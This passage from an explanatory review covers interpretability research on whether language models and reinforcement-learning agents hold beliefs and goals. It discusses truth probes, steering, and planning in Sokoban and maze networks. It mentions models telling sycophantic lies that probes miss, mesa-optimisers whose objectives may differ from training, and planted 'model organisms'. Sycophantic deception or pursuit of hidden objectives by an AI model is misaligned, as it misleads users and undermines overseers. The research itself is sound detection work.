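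A probe can minimise this loss by tracking any feature that exactly one statement in each pair has, even if that feature isn't truth. The probe gives 1 to the statement that has the feature and 0 to the other. If *x*⁺ has the feature, the first term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0. If *x*⁻ has it, the first term is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0. The smaller of the two numbers is 0 in both cases, so the second term is also 0. The total loss is therefore 0, which is the minimum because neither term can be negative.

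A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks falsehood can both have a loss of 0, so the loss alone cannot show which end of the probe's scale stands for "true". A probe could also track something other than truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann's best-known example is "most Westerners believe this". Suppose most Westerners believe that bats are blind. A probe that tracks popular opinion gives 1 to "Bats are blind" and 0 to "Bats are not blind". A probe that tracks truth does the reverse, and both have a loss of 0.

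A probe for popular opinion achieves a low loss only on pairs where most people hold a view. If most people have no view on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, the probe gives 0 to both statements, and its loss is 1. A researcher could include such questions to rule it out. But the loss also penalises a network for being uncertain, since 0.5 for both statements gives a loss of 0.25. Such questions also wouldn't rule out alternatives that always favour one statement, such as the opinions of a character with a view on everything.

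A rival set of opinions can mislead the probe only if the network represents it, and networks do seem to represent other people's opinions. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), capable models are told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup itself. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looked for such a difference in a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Most heads contained little information about what a story's protagonist believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers could predict it with over 80 percent accuracy. A method that accepts any consistent set of opinions could therefore find the protagonist's opinions instead of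 the model's.

### Four criteria for a belief

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means the readings should mostly be right on claims where one would expect the network to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a network only if they help explain its success, and that true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter must start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but need not assume this about monetary policy.

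Coherence requires the readings to fit together logically. If the network marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim should not change its mark. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Many theories of belief require this consistency. More simply, if a network marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, nobody could say what it believed about the cup's position.

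The uniformity criterion requires a network to represent truth in the same way for every subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. Researchers need uniformity because they most want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the right answer, and they can't train a probe on those subjects.

Finally, the use criterion requires the network to rely on the mark when it produces text. This ties the representation to action, as most accounts of belief do. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with an imagined test in which a model recommends whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change the activations so that the network marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the mark.

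Testing for an internal representation by changing it and observing the output is harder for belief than for grammar. Changing a word's representation from plural to singular should make a network predict "is" instead of "are", and researchers need to know little else to predict this. A belief has no such fixed effect, since an honest adviser and a swindler who know the same truth will say different things.

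Herrmann and Levinstein chose two of these requirements partly for convenience. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a network that tracked truth by different means in different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth. They also chose accuracy over reasonableness partly because accuracy is easier to test. In principle, a network trained entirely on falsehoods would have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all wrong. In Carnap's terms, uniformity makes the new concept of belief more fruitful but does little to keep it similar to the ordinary one. We say that a person has beliefs about both cities and numbers without checking whether the person's brain encodes them in the same way. A network that failed only on uniformity could therefore still have beliefs in the ordinary sense, whereas a mark that had no influence on anything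 could hardly be a belief.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed three criteria for whether a network represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. Her information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property, which corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition. Her use criterion requires the network to use those activations for its task, and Herrmann and Levinstein adopt nearly the same condition. Her third criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activations could in principle be wrong about the property. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this redundant for beliefs, because any system that can mark claims as true can mark a false one as true. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in Harding's list, because coherence concerns logical relations between claims and uniformity concerns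 the range of subjects the claims cover.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are each insufficient on their own to identify a belief. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate, and Burns and colleagues' probes were trained for coherence, but neither set reliably found truth. A network might represent sentence length uniformly across subjects, and it certainly uses the difference between singular and plural, but these representations aren't beliefs.

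Even a representation that meets all four criteria might track popular opinion instead of the network's own beliefs. Popular opinion is accurate on settled facts, flips under negation and covers most subjects. Representing it would be useful to a network trained on human writing, because people tend to write what they believe. Testing the network on popular misconceptions helps, but if the probe classifies "Bats are blind" as true, the network may share the misconception. To tell which of the two the probe has found, researchers need to know independently what the network believes. For instance, they could first teach it a false claim that hardly anyone else believes.

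### Testing all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the main activations that pass from layer to layer and on individual attention heads. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights also define a direction, a fixed set of proportions in which to raise or lower the activations. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the models along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, so the models also did well on uniformity. The results were particularly good for individual attention heads.

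Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence when they used calibrated probes, whose outputs should match how often claims are true, and when they tested probes on datasets not used in training. This might mean that the networks are inconsistent, but an imperfect probe could produce the same result. Suppose a network correctly marks every claim and its negation as true or false, and a probe misreads 10 percent of the marks at random. The probe will then give the same verdict on a claim and its negation in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of pairs. To attribute the contradictions to the network, a researcher would need to show that they are more common than the probe's errors predict, or that they appear in the model's output and behavior.

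How uniform the results look also depends on how the probe was trained. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes transferred well between five types of truth and to most existing tests of honesty. They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On these, they ranked the true answer above the false one only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. This failure is serious because people especially want to know what a chatbot believes when it agrees with them.

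The probes did equally badly on a second new dataset, in which the user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie. That result is less worrying because even a probe that detected truth perfectly would get those labels wrong. The dataset tests whether a probe detects deception rather than truth.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this to suggest that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes had recovered only part of it. But a linear probe has thousands of weights and may be adding together separate signals, one for each domain, so its success does not establish that the network has a single signal for truth. A stronger test would be to train the probe on every domain except sycophantic lies and see whether it could detect those.

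### Whether the network uses its confidence

If a network uses an internal estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, changing that estimate should change its decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by studying models' decisions about whether to answer a question. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They used a separate set of questions to adjust these probabilities so that they matched the model's accuracy more closely. They also asked the models to rate their own confidence.

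The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. They told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effects of the alternatives the researchers considered, including the question's difficulty, its topic, and how easy the relevant facts were to look up. When the instructions set a minimum confidence for answering, the models adjusted their behaviour to it.

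These correlations could have a common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma. They selected 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly did, all answered correctly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's, then added or subtracted a small multiple of the difference while Gemma processed new questions. Gemma declined less often when they added it and more often when they subtracted it. Dejan's *AI Influence With Confidence Threshold Manipulation*, an online summary of the study, reports that the share of questions declined ranged from 66.5 to 7.0 percent.

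The steering direction may not represent confidence alone, however. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by the gap between Gemma's probability for its answer and its probability for abstaining. The groups therefore differed both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to choosing "5", so steering might have changed its tendency to choose "5" without changing its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that steering worked mainly by shifting probability between the options, rather than by changing the rule that turns probability into a choice. But a shift of probability away from abstaining is very close to the behaviour they wanted to explain. They used activations from the round with the fifth option to capture confidence where the model was using it to decide. It would be useful to also derive the direction from the first round, where abstaining was impossible,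 and test whether it has the same effect.

A model's own confidence rating also helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for its answer probabilities, although the rating was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes found that the activations just before the answer contained more information than either measure. A researcher who uses a single number for the model's degree of belief may therefore miss something that influences its decisions.

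### Competing answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied cases where a model must choose between what it learned in training and what its user says. For example, a user might say that the capital of France is New York and then ask what the capital is. They treat "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and define a belief by its role in guiding behaviour, so they don't have to assume that a network's beliefs are true.

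To measure how strongly each answer is present, the researchers copied activations from the model's reasoning into a second run of the same model, where they replaced the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, for example, the activations counted as containing Paris. An answer's belief dominance is the share of the examined positions and layers whose activations contain that answer. The table gives the median, over 300 factual questions, of the true answer's dominance minus the false answer's.

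| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| States the false answer as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| States it and says to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| States it and says to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

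Some of these differences are what we would expect of beliefs. Stating a falsehood had a much larger effect than mentioning the words, and an encyclopedia had a larger effect than Reddit. The last row is harder to interpret, because a person told to treat the user as authoritative might answer "New York" but would still believe that the capital is Paris. In Gemma, that instruction shifted the measure more than the encyclopedia did. Belief dominance therefore seems to partly reflect which answer the model is preparing to give, whether or not it takes that answer to be true.

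Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also took activations that contained the answer a model had not chosen and added them repeatedly during its reasoning. This moved the relative probability of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50 percent by chance. A case counted as a success even if the model's answer stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that these activations influence the decision, but weaker evidence that they represent a claim. Adding activations that contain "New York" could make the model more likely to write those words without affecting any judgement about France. An experimenter could check by then asking the model which city has the Eiffel Tower or where the French parliament meets. If the model had come to believe that New York was the capital of France, some of those answers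 should change too.

### The best direction for reading and for steering

Researchers often train a probe to find a direction in a network's activations that tracks whether statements are true, then steer along that direction to see whether the network uses it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the best direction for probing is usually not the best one for steering.

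A probe can separate true sentences from false ones well and still be ineffective for steering. Suppose a network has two activations that vary independently among sentences of the same kind. The first is on average 2 units higher for true sentences than for false ones, with a variance of 4 within each group. The second is only 1 unit higher, but its variance is 0.25. The probe that best separates true from false weights each activation by its average difference divided by its variance. This gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the probe relies mainly on the second activation. But changing a typical false sentence to a typical true one would move the activations by (2, 1), mainly in the first. If later layers respond to the first activation, steering by the probe's weights will have little effect.

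Sadeghi and Becker compared these two directions and a range of intermediate ones in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used true and false answers to questions that often attract misconceptions, and positive and negative reviews. A stronger push changes more of a model's behaviour, related or not, so they adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering lay closer to the difference between the averages than the best probe did, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact direction that steered best was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 percent more effect than the difference between the averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used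 matching texts.

If steering along a probe's direction does nothing, the network may therefore still use a representation of truth, and the probe's weights may just be a poor way to change it. Researchers should also try steering along the difference between the averages before concluding that the criterion of use is not met. Finding two best directions also does not by itself show that a network has two representations, because in the example a single difference between true and false sentences produces both.

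Directions for reading also transferred better than directions for steering when Sadeghi and Becker moved them from one model to another. They fitted a conversion between the models' activations on neutral text. A converted probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the receiving model's above-chance performance. The converted steering direction kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the standards Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

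In a further experiment, they steered the models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Among questions the models had got wrong, the share they declined rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where their wrong answer had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had kept repeating the same one. This fits the idea that steering shifts a confidence the model already has, and changes the decision only when that confidence is low. Steering rarely led to a correct answer.

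### Belief as a probability over hidden states

Some researchers use "belief" in a more technical sense, to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that produces a text. A hidden Markov model is a simple process of this kind. At each step it is in one of several states that an observer cannot see. It prints a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state, and may then move to another state.

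Imagine a machine with two states. In state A it prints F 90 percent of the time and Q otherwise, and in state B it prints F only 20 percent of the time. After each letter it has a 10 percent chance of switching states. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one half. If the machine then prints an F, the observer should update by Bayes' rule and allow for a switch:

new belief = *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾)

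Here *η* is the old belief, written as a list of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each starting state, the probability that the machine prints *x* and ends in each state. For the letter F, the rows of the table are (0.81, 0.09) for a start in A and (0.02, 0.18) for a start in B. Multiplying the old belief, (0.5, 0.5), by this table gives (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives about (0.75, 0.25). The observer should now think there is about a 75 percent chance that the machine is in state A and about a 73 percent chance that the next letter will be F.

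In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models contain such distributions. They gave six small open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of the hidden Markov models were new, so the language models' training data is unlikely to have included them. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

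The researchers then trained linear probes to read the correct distribution from the activations. For each combination of model and process, the probe on the best layer accounted for 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the correct probabilities. Probes trained on randomly shuffled distributions failed almost completely, so the pattern was not an artifact of fitting the probes.

In the two-state machine, a probe that seems to read the observer's belief may be reading the prediction, because the probability of A determines the probability that F comes next, and vice versa. One of the four families of processes in the study had this problem, but the other three did not, because different beliefs could lead to the same prediction for the next letter. For example, in a machine that repeats F, F, Q, the next letter is certain to be F before either F, but the letter after that is F in one case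 and Q in the other. In these three families, the probes recovered information about the hidden state that the next-letter prediction does not contain.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that the probe had identified. When they put in values for the correct distribution, the models predicted nearly as well as before. Values for an unrelated distribution made the predictions much worse. Some results were weaker for the smallest of the six models. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the findings apply to cases where models predict well and don't show how common those cases are.

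*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) warns against inferring from a successful probe that the network uses the information the probe reads. In processes where tracking the hidden state matters most, probes could already read the belief from the first three layers, but replacing the activations there, even all of them at once, did not have the expected effect on the predictions.

These distributions share some features with ordinary belief that a simple true-or-false label lacks. They come in exact degrees, and a mathematical rule specifies how they should change with each new piece of evidence. They also affect what the network does next, at least in later layers. But they concern the machine that produces the text, which the network keeps track of, rather than the world the text describes. The letters F and Q are not about anything, so they give the network no claim to accept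 or deny.

A mark for truth inside the network applies to claims about the world. A claim such as "Paris is in France" can be false and has logical consequences, and the coherence criterion tests whether the network's marks are consistent with those consequences. However, there is no clear standard for how the network should update, because nobody can calculate how confident it ought to be in a historical fact after training on much of the internet.

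The two senses may be connected in ordinary text, where the hidden state includes facts about the writer. To predict the next sentence of an essay claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, a network needs to track what the writer believes. Whether the landing happened matters less, although recognising the claim as false may help the network infer what kind of person wrote the essay. A network that predicts text well could therefore have accurate beliefs in the technical sense that are mostly about other people's opinions. Truth probes have trouble excluding features that represent such opinions.

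## Looking for goals and plans inside the network

A network's beliefs do not reveal what it is trying to do, so researchers have asked two narrower questions about goals. Does the network search over possible actions and rank their outcomes? Does it contain a representation of a target that researchers can change to redirect its behaviour?

### Search as a sign of a goal

The question about search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is such a search, for weights that do well on the training objective. If the trained network also runs a search of this kind, they call it a mesa-optimiser. They worried that its objective might differ from the one its developers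 trained it on.

A simple route-finding program meets the definition. It lists the routes through a maze, calculates the length of each and takes the shortest. Someone who found the line of code that scores the routes could predict the program's route through a new maze, and could make it take the longest route by changing that line. A network that worked this way would have a goal that investigators could read and edit.

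However, on an interpretationist view, a system can pursue a goal without searching, as a chess network might if it has learned to recognise strong moves without working out where they lead. A system can also search without having a lasting goal. A car's navigation system compares many routes to whatever address the driver enters, and stops using that address when the trip ends. A language model that plans how to carry out a user's request may be similar. Evidence of search therefore shows how a system chooses, but investigators still have to find out what it is searching for and whether that stays the same.

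### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a representation of a target in a network that Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, predictions of whether the network would reach the cheese, based on three measures of distance, were right 82.4 percent of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the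 path.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. Eleven channels had high values where the cheese was. To see whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values recorded in another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. An edit could work without changing the move, because the same move at the fork can lead toward the cheese in either place.

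The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one activation, out of 32,768, that corresponded to a chosen spot in the maze. The network often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though spots far from its usual path to the top right corner were hard to target. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

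These edits may have changed the network's beliefs rather than its goals. A shopper who hears that the grocer has moved walks to a different street but still wants the same groceries. Mini and colleagues' results fit this reading. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Removing this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector made no difference, though one might expect it to strengthen a desire for cheese.

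### Plans in a box-pushing network

The best evidence about search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network for such puzzles. It learns from rewards alone and has no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves, yet it solves more levels if it has to wait a few turns before starting. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, and two groups have trained networks of this design to test whether it does.

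In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained probes on the activations of an agent that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than probes given the level itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

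The routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the decoded plan first took a box along an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five turns in each of 1,000 games, and the decoded plans came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

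To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player or box would never use, and to mark the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level the long way. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

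| Layer edited | Player's route, probe edit | Player's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits to the first layer, made as a control, also sent the box the long way in nearly a third of cases, so the 56.2 percent for boxes in that layer is less impressive than it would look alone. The other effects are much larger than random edits would produce.

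In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe for the boxes predicted over 90 percent of pushes 50 moves ahead. They then edited single squares and counted how often the next action changed as intended. The prediction scores in the table, out of 100, combine how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right.

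| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Average effect of editing | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the boxes, the best case counts an edit as successful if the network could be made to push a box in at least one of the three other directions without obviously trapping it. This figure is much higher than the average because the network often did not follow edits that would have trapped a box. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. One would expect a system with a goal to behave this way, but the researchers suggest a more mundane explanation. They had edited only one square at a time, so the activations for the other squares still contained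 the old plan.

The researchers could both read and change the network's representation of how the boxes would move. The probe for the next target comes closest to reading a goal, but editing what it reads had the smallest effect.

The player also often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. Making it wait six turns at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. While the player circled, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other games. The network seems to have learned to delay moves it could not undo until it had a longer plan.

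### Whether the Sokoban network searches

A system can have a plan without having searched for it. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They found no representation in the network of how good each plan was. The network also did not need more time on levels where a standard search program has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

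A year later, part of the same group studied the weights directly and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store the plan in a form readable without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for boxes changed the player's action as intended 86.3 percent of the time.

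The network starts building a plan by marking a few squares beside the boxes and the targets. Weights that connect neighbouring squares then extend these marks forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, continuing straight ahead where they can. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. Where two directions are both active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. When the researchers deleted the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

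The researchers also predicted from this account that stronger extending weights should let the network hold longer paths together. They multiplied those weights by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 grids solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real mesa-optimiser. It does represent competing paths, drop bad ones and settle on one, but it is doubtful that it ranks them by an objective. The researchers suggest that the strength of a path's activations also serves as an estimate of its value. But the training reward deducted 0.1 for every move, so a path's value depends partly on its length, which these activations do not encode. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, which does not require comparing their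 lengths. The researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths.

The network therefore searches in a loose sense, but it does not clearly meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Its preference for short paths is built into how it plans, and nobody has found a separate score that represents it. An investigator could read the route-finding program's objective and predict its choices everywhere, but would have to understand the Sokoban network's whole planning process to see which path it will favour. The investigator may find that in unusual levels the network favours a path that would not earn the most training reward.

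### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies both kinds of test to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. The model received a text map of a grid showing its position, the walls and a goal square, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It wrote out reasoning before each move. The researchers used 300 grids in five sizes, with layouts ranging from fully open to maze-like. The model chose the best available move 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent of the time in the largest.

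They then changed the grids in ways that left the task equally hard, by reflecting or rotating them, flipping them along a diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not just relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right. In another test, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it always did.

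It was less reliable when the key was useless. On grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model needs a key to open a door. Including such explanations only on grids with doors would help separate the two causes.

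To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1 percent of squares correctly, but a more flexible one reached 75.7 percent. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares around the true position marked as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the correct one. The maps' accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent after the model reasoned.

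The researchers used other probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best of them predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 percent from those after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. The activations from before the reasoning were more informative about runs of five or more moves, though the first five moves were all correct in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the general layout towards the immediate choice. The improvement for the next move is not very surprising, since the model has usually chosen that move in its written reasoning by then.

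The two kinds of evidence agree in some respects. In larger grids, the model performed worse and the probes located the agent and the goal less accurately. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent would have been right on the decoded map, which could mean that the model was heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map of the grid.

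This explanation of the mistakes is plausible but not well established. The real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, with an average accuracy of about 87 percent. Conversely, 61 to 87 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so many of the disagreements may come from errors in the probe. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But with ten candidate positions, a move has more ways to count as right, even if the model used none of them.

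The editing experiment was also inconclusive. The researchers took pairs of small grids that called for different moves and copied the model's activations for one grid into its run on the other. Copying them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them in every layer always did. Replacing every layer's activations for the description of a grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so its success is little evidence of where the model represents its goal. The single-layer failures do not show that the representation is missing, because the information may be spread over many layers. The study therefore found information about the goal and the route inside the model, but has not shown that the model uses the activations that the probes read.

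### What entitles a probe to the label "goal"

Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to try to detect goal-directedness in general, without first knowing what the goal is. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the classifiers use a network's activations to tell whether it was trained on sparse or dense rewards, and Xu and Rivera take sparse rewards to correspond to goal-directedness. A sparse reward comes only when an agent achieves the outcome, such as reaching the end of a maze, while a dense reward also comes for smaller steps, such as each move that brings the end closer. Linking sparse rewards to goal-directedness has some appeal, because an agent that gets no reward until the end has to learn a long series of moves that are rewarded only together.

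But the label describes how a network was trained, and what matters is what the network does now. A network that never reached the exit during training would have learned nothing from its sparse reward, yet it would still be labeled goal-directed. Two networks trained in different ways could also, in principle, end up with identical weights. They would behave identically in every maze, but only one would be labeled goal-directed. Even a correct classification would leave out the most useful information, which is what the network's goal is. The cheese-seeking network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, and classifying it as goal-directed would not show whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

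Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to all such probes is that the same goal may take a different form in every system, so a probe that detects the pursuit of cheese in one network could be useless in another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, given each network's weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned.

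This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier used raw weights, whereas the probes in the maze and Sokoban studies used activations. Weights are hard to compare between networks, because swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, reorders its weights without changing what it does. Sorting points into two groups also barely counts as a goal. The objection is sound, but it counts against a universal goal detector, not against studying one network at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in five Sokoban networks, but all five had the same design.

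Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. Their example is a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing in its brain represents cheese itself, even if cheese is its goal. They add that a system might represent only its progress. They cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked how far an animal had got through a task, whatever the goal. The language model in the grid may do something similar, since probes could estimate its distance from the goal to within about three steps.

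Causal editing answers part of this criticism. If researchers change some activations and the box takes exactly the route they specified, they have good reason to say that those activations represent the route. Their evidence then includes what the activations do in the network, not only how someone labeled the training data. Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits based on the earlier Sokoban probes worked less well because the probes had partly read activations that only accompany the plan.

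Editing a channel cannot by itself show whether the channel stands for cheese or for yellow things. To find out, researchers also need to record the channel in mazes with white cheese and yellow blocks, like those in the behavioural tests. Editing also doesn't help if the system has no internal representation of its goal.

It is also hard to tell an edited goal from an edited belief. An edit that changed only the goal would leave the network's representation of its surroundings intact. The maze network, for example, would still register where the cheese was but would head somewhere else. The closest example in these studies is a second vector that Mini and colleagues made, which drew the network towards the top right corner while the cheese was still in the maze. They obtained it by comparing each maze with a copy in which the path at the top right went further up. Adding the vector might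 have made the network favour the corner, or might only have made it represent the corner as further up than it was.

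## Testing the tests on models with known goals and beliefs

A truth probe, or a search for the goal that best fits a system's behaviour, always returns some answer. To find out how often that answer is right, researchers need cases where they know the right answer by other means, and ordinary networks provide few of these. So they try to create such cases by training a claim or an objective into a model, and then check whether a test can find it. Researchers usually call such a model a "model organism", and here it is also called a "planted model". Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests that have no accepted standard to be checked against, and a planted model is an attempt to create one.

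### Planting a false fact

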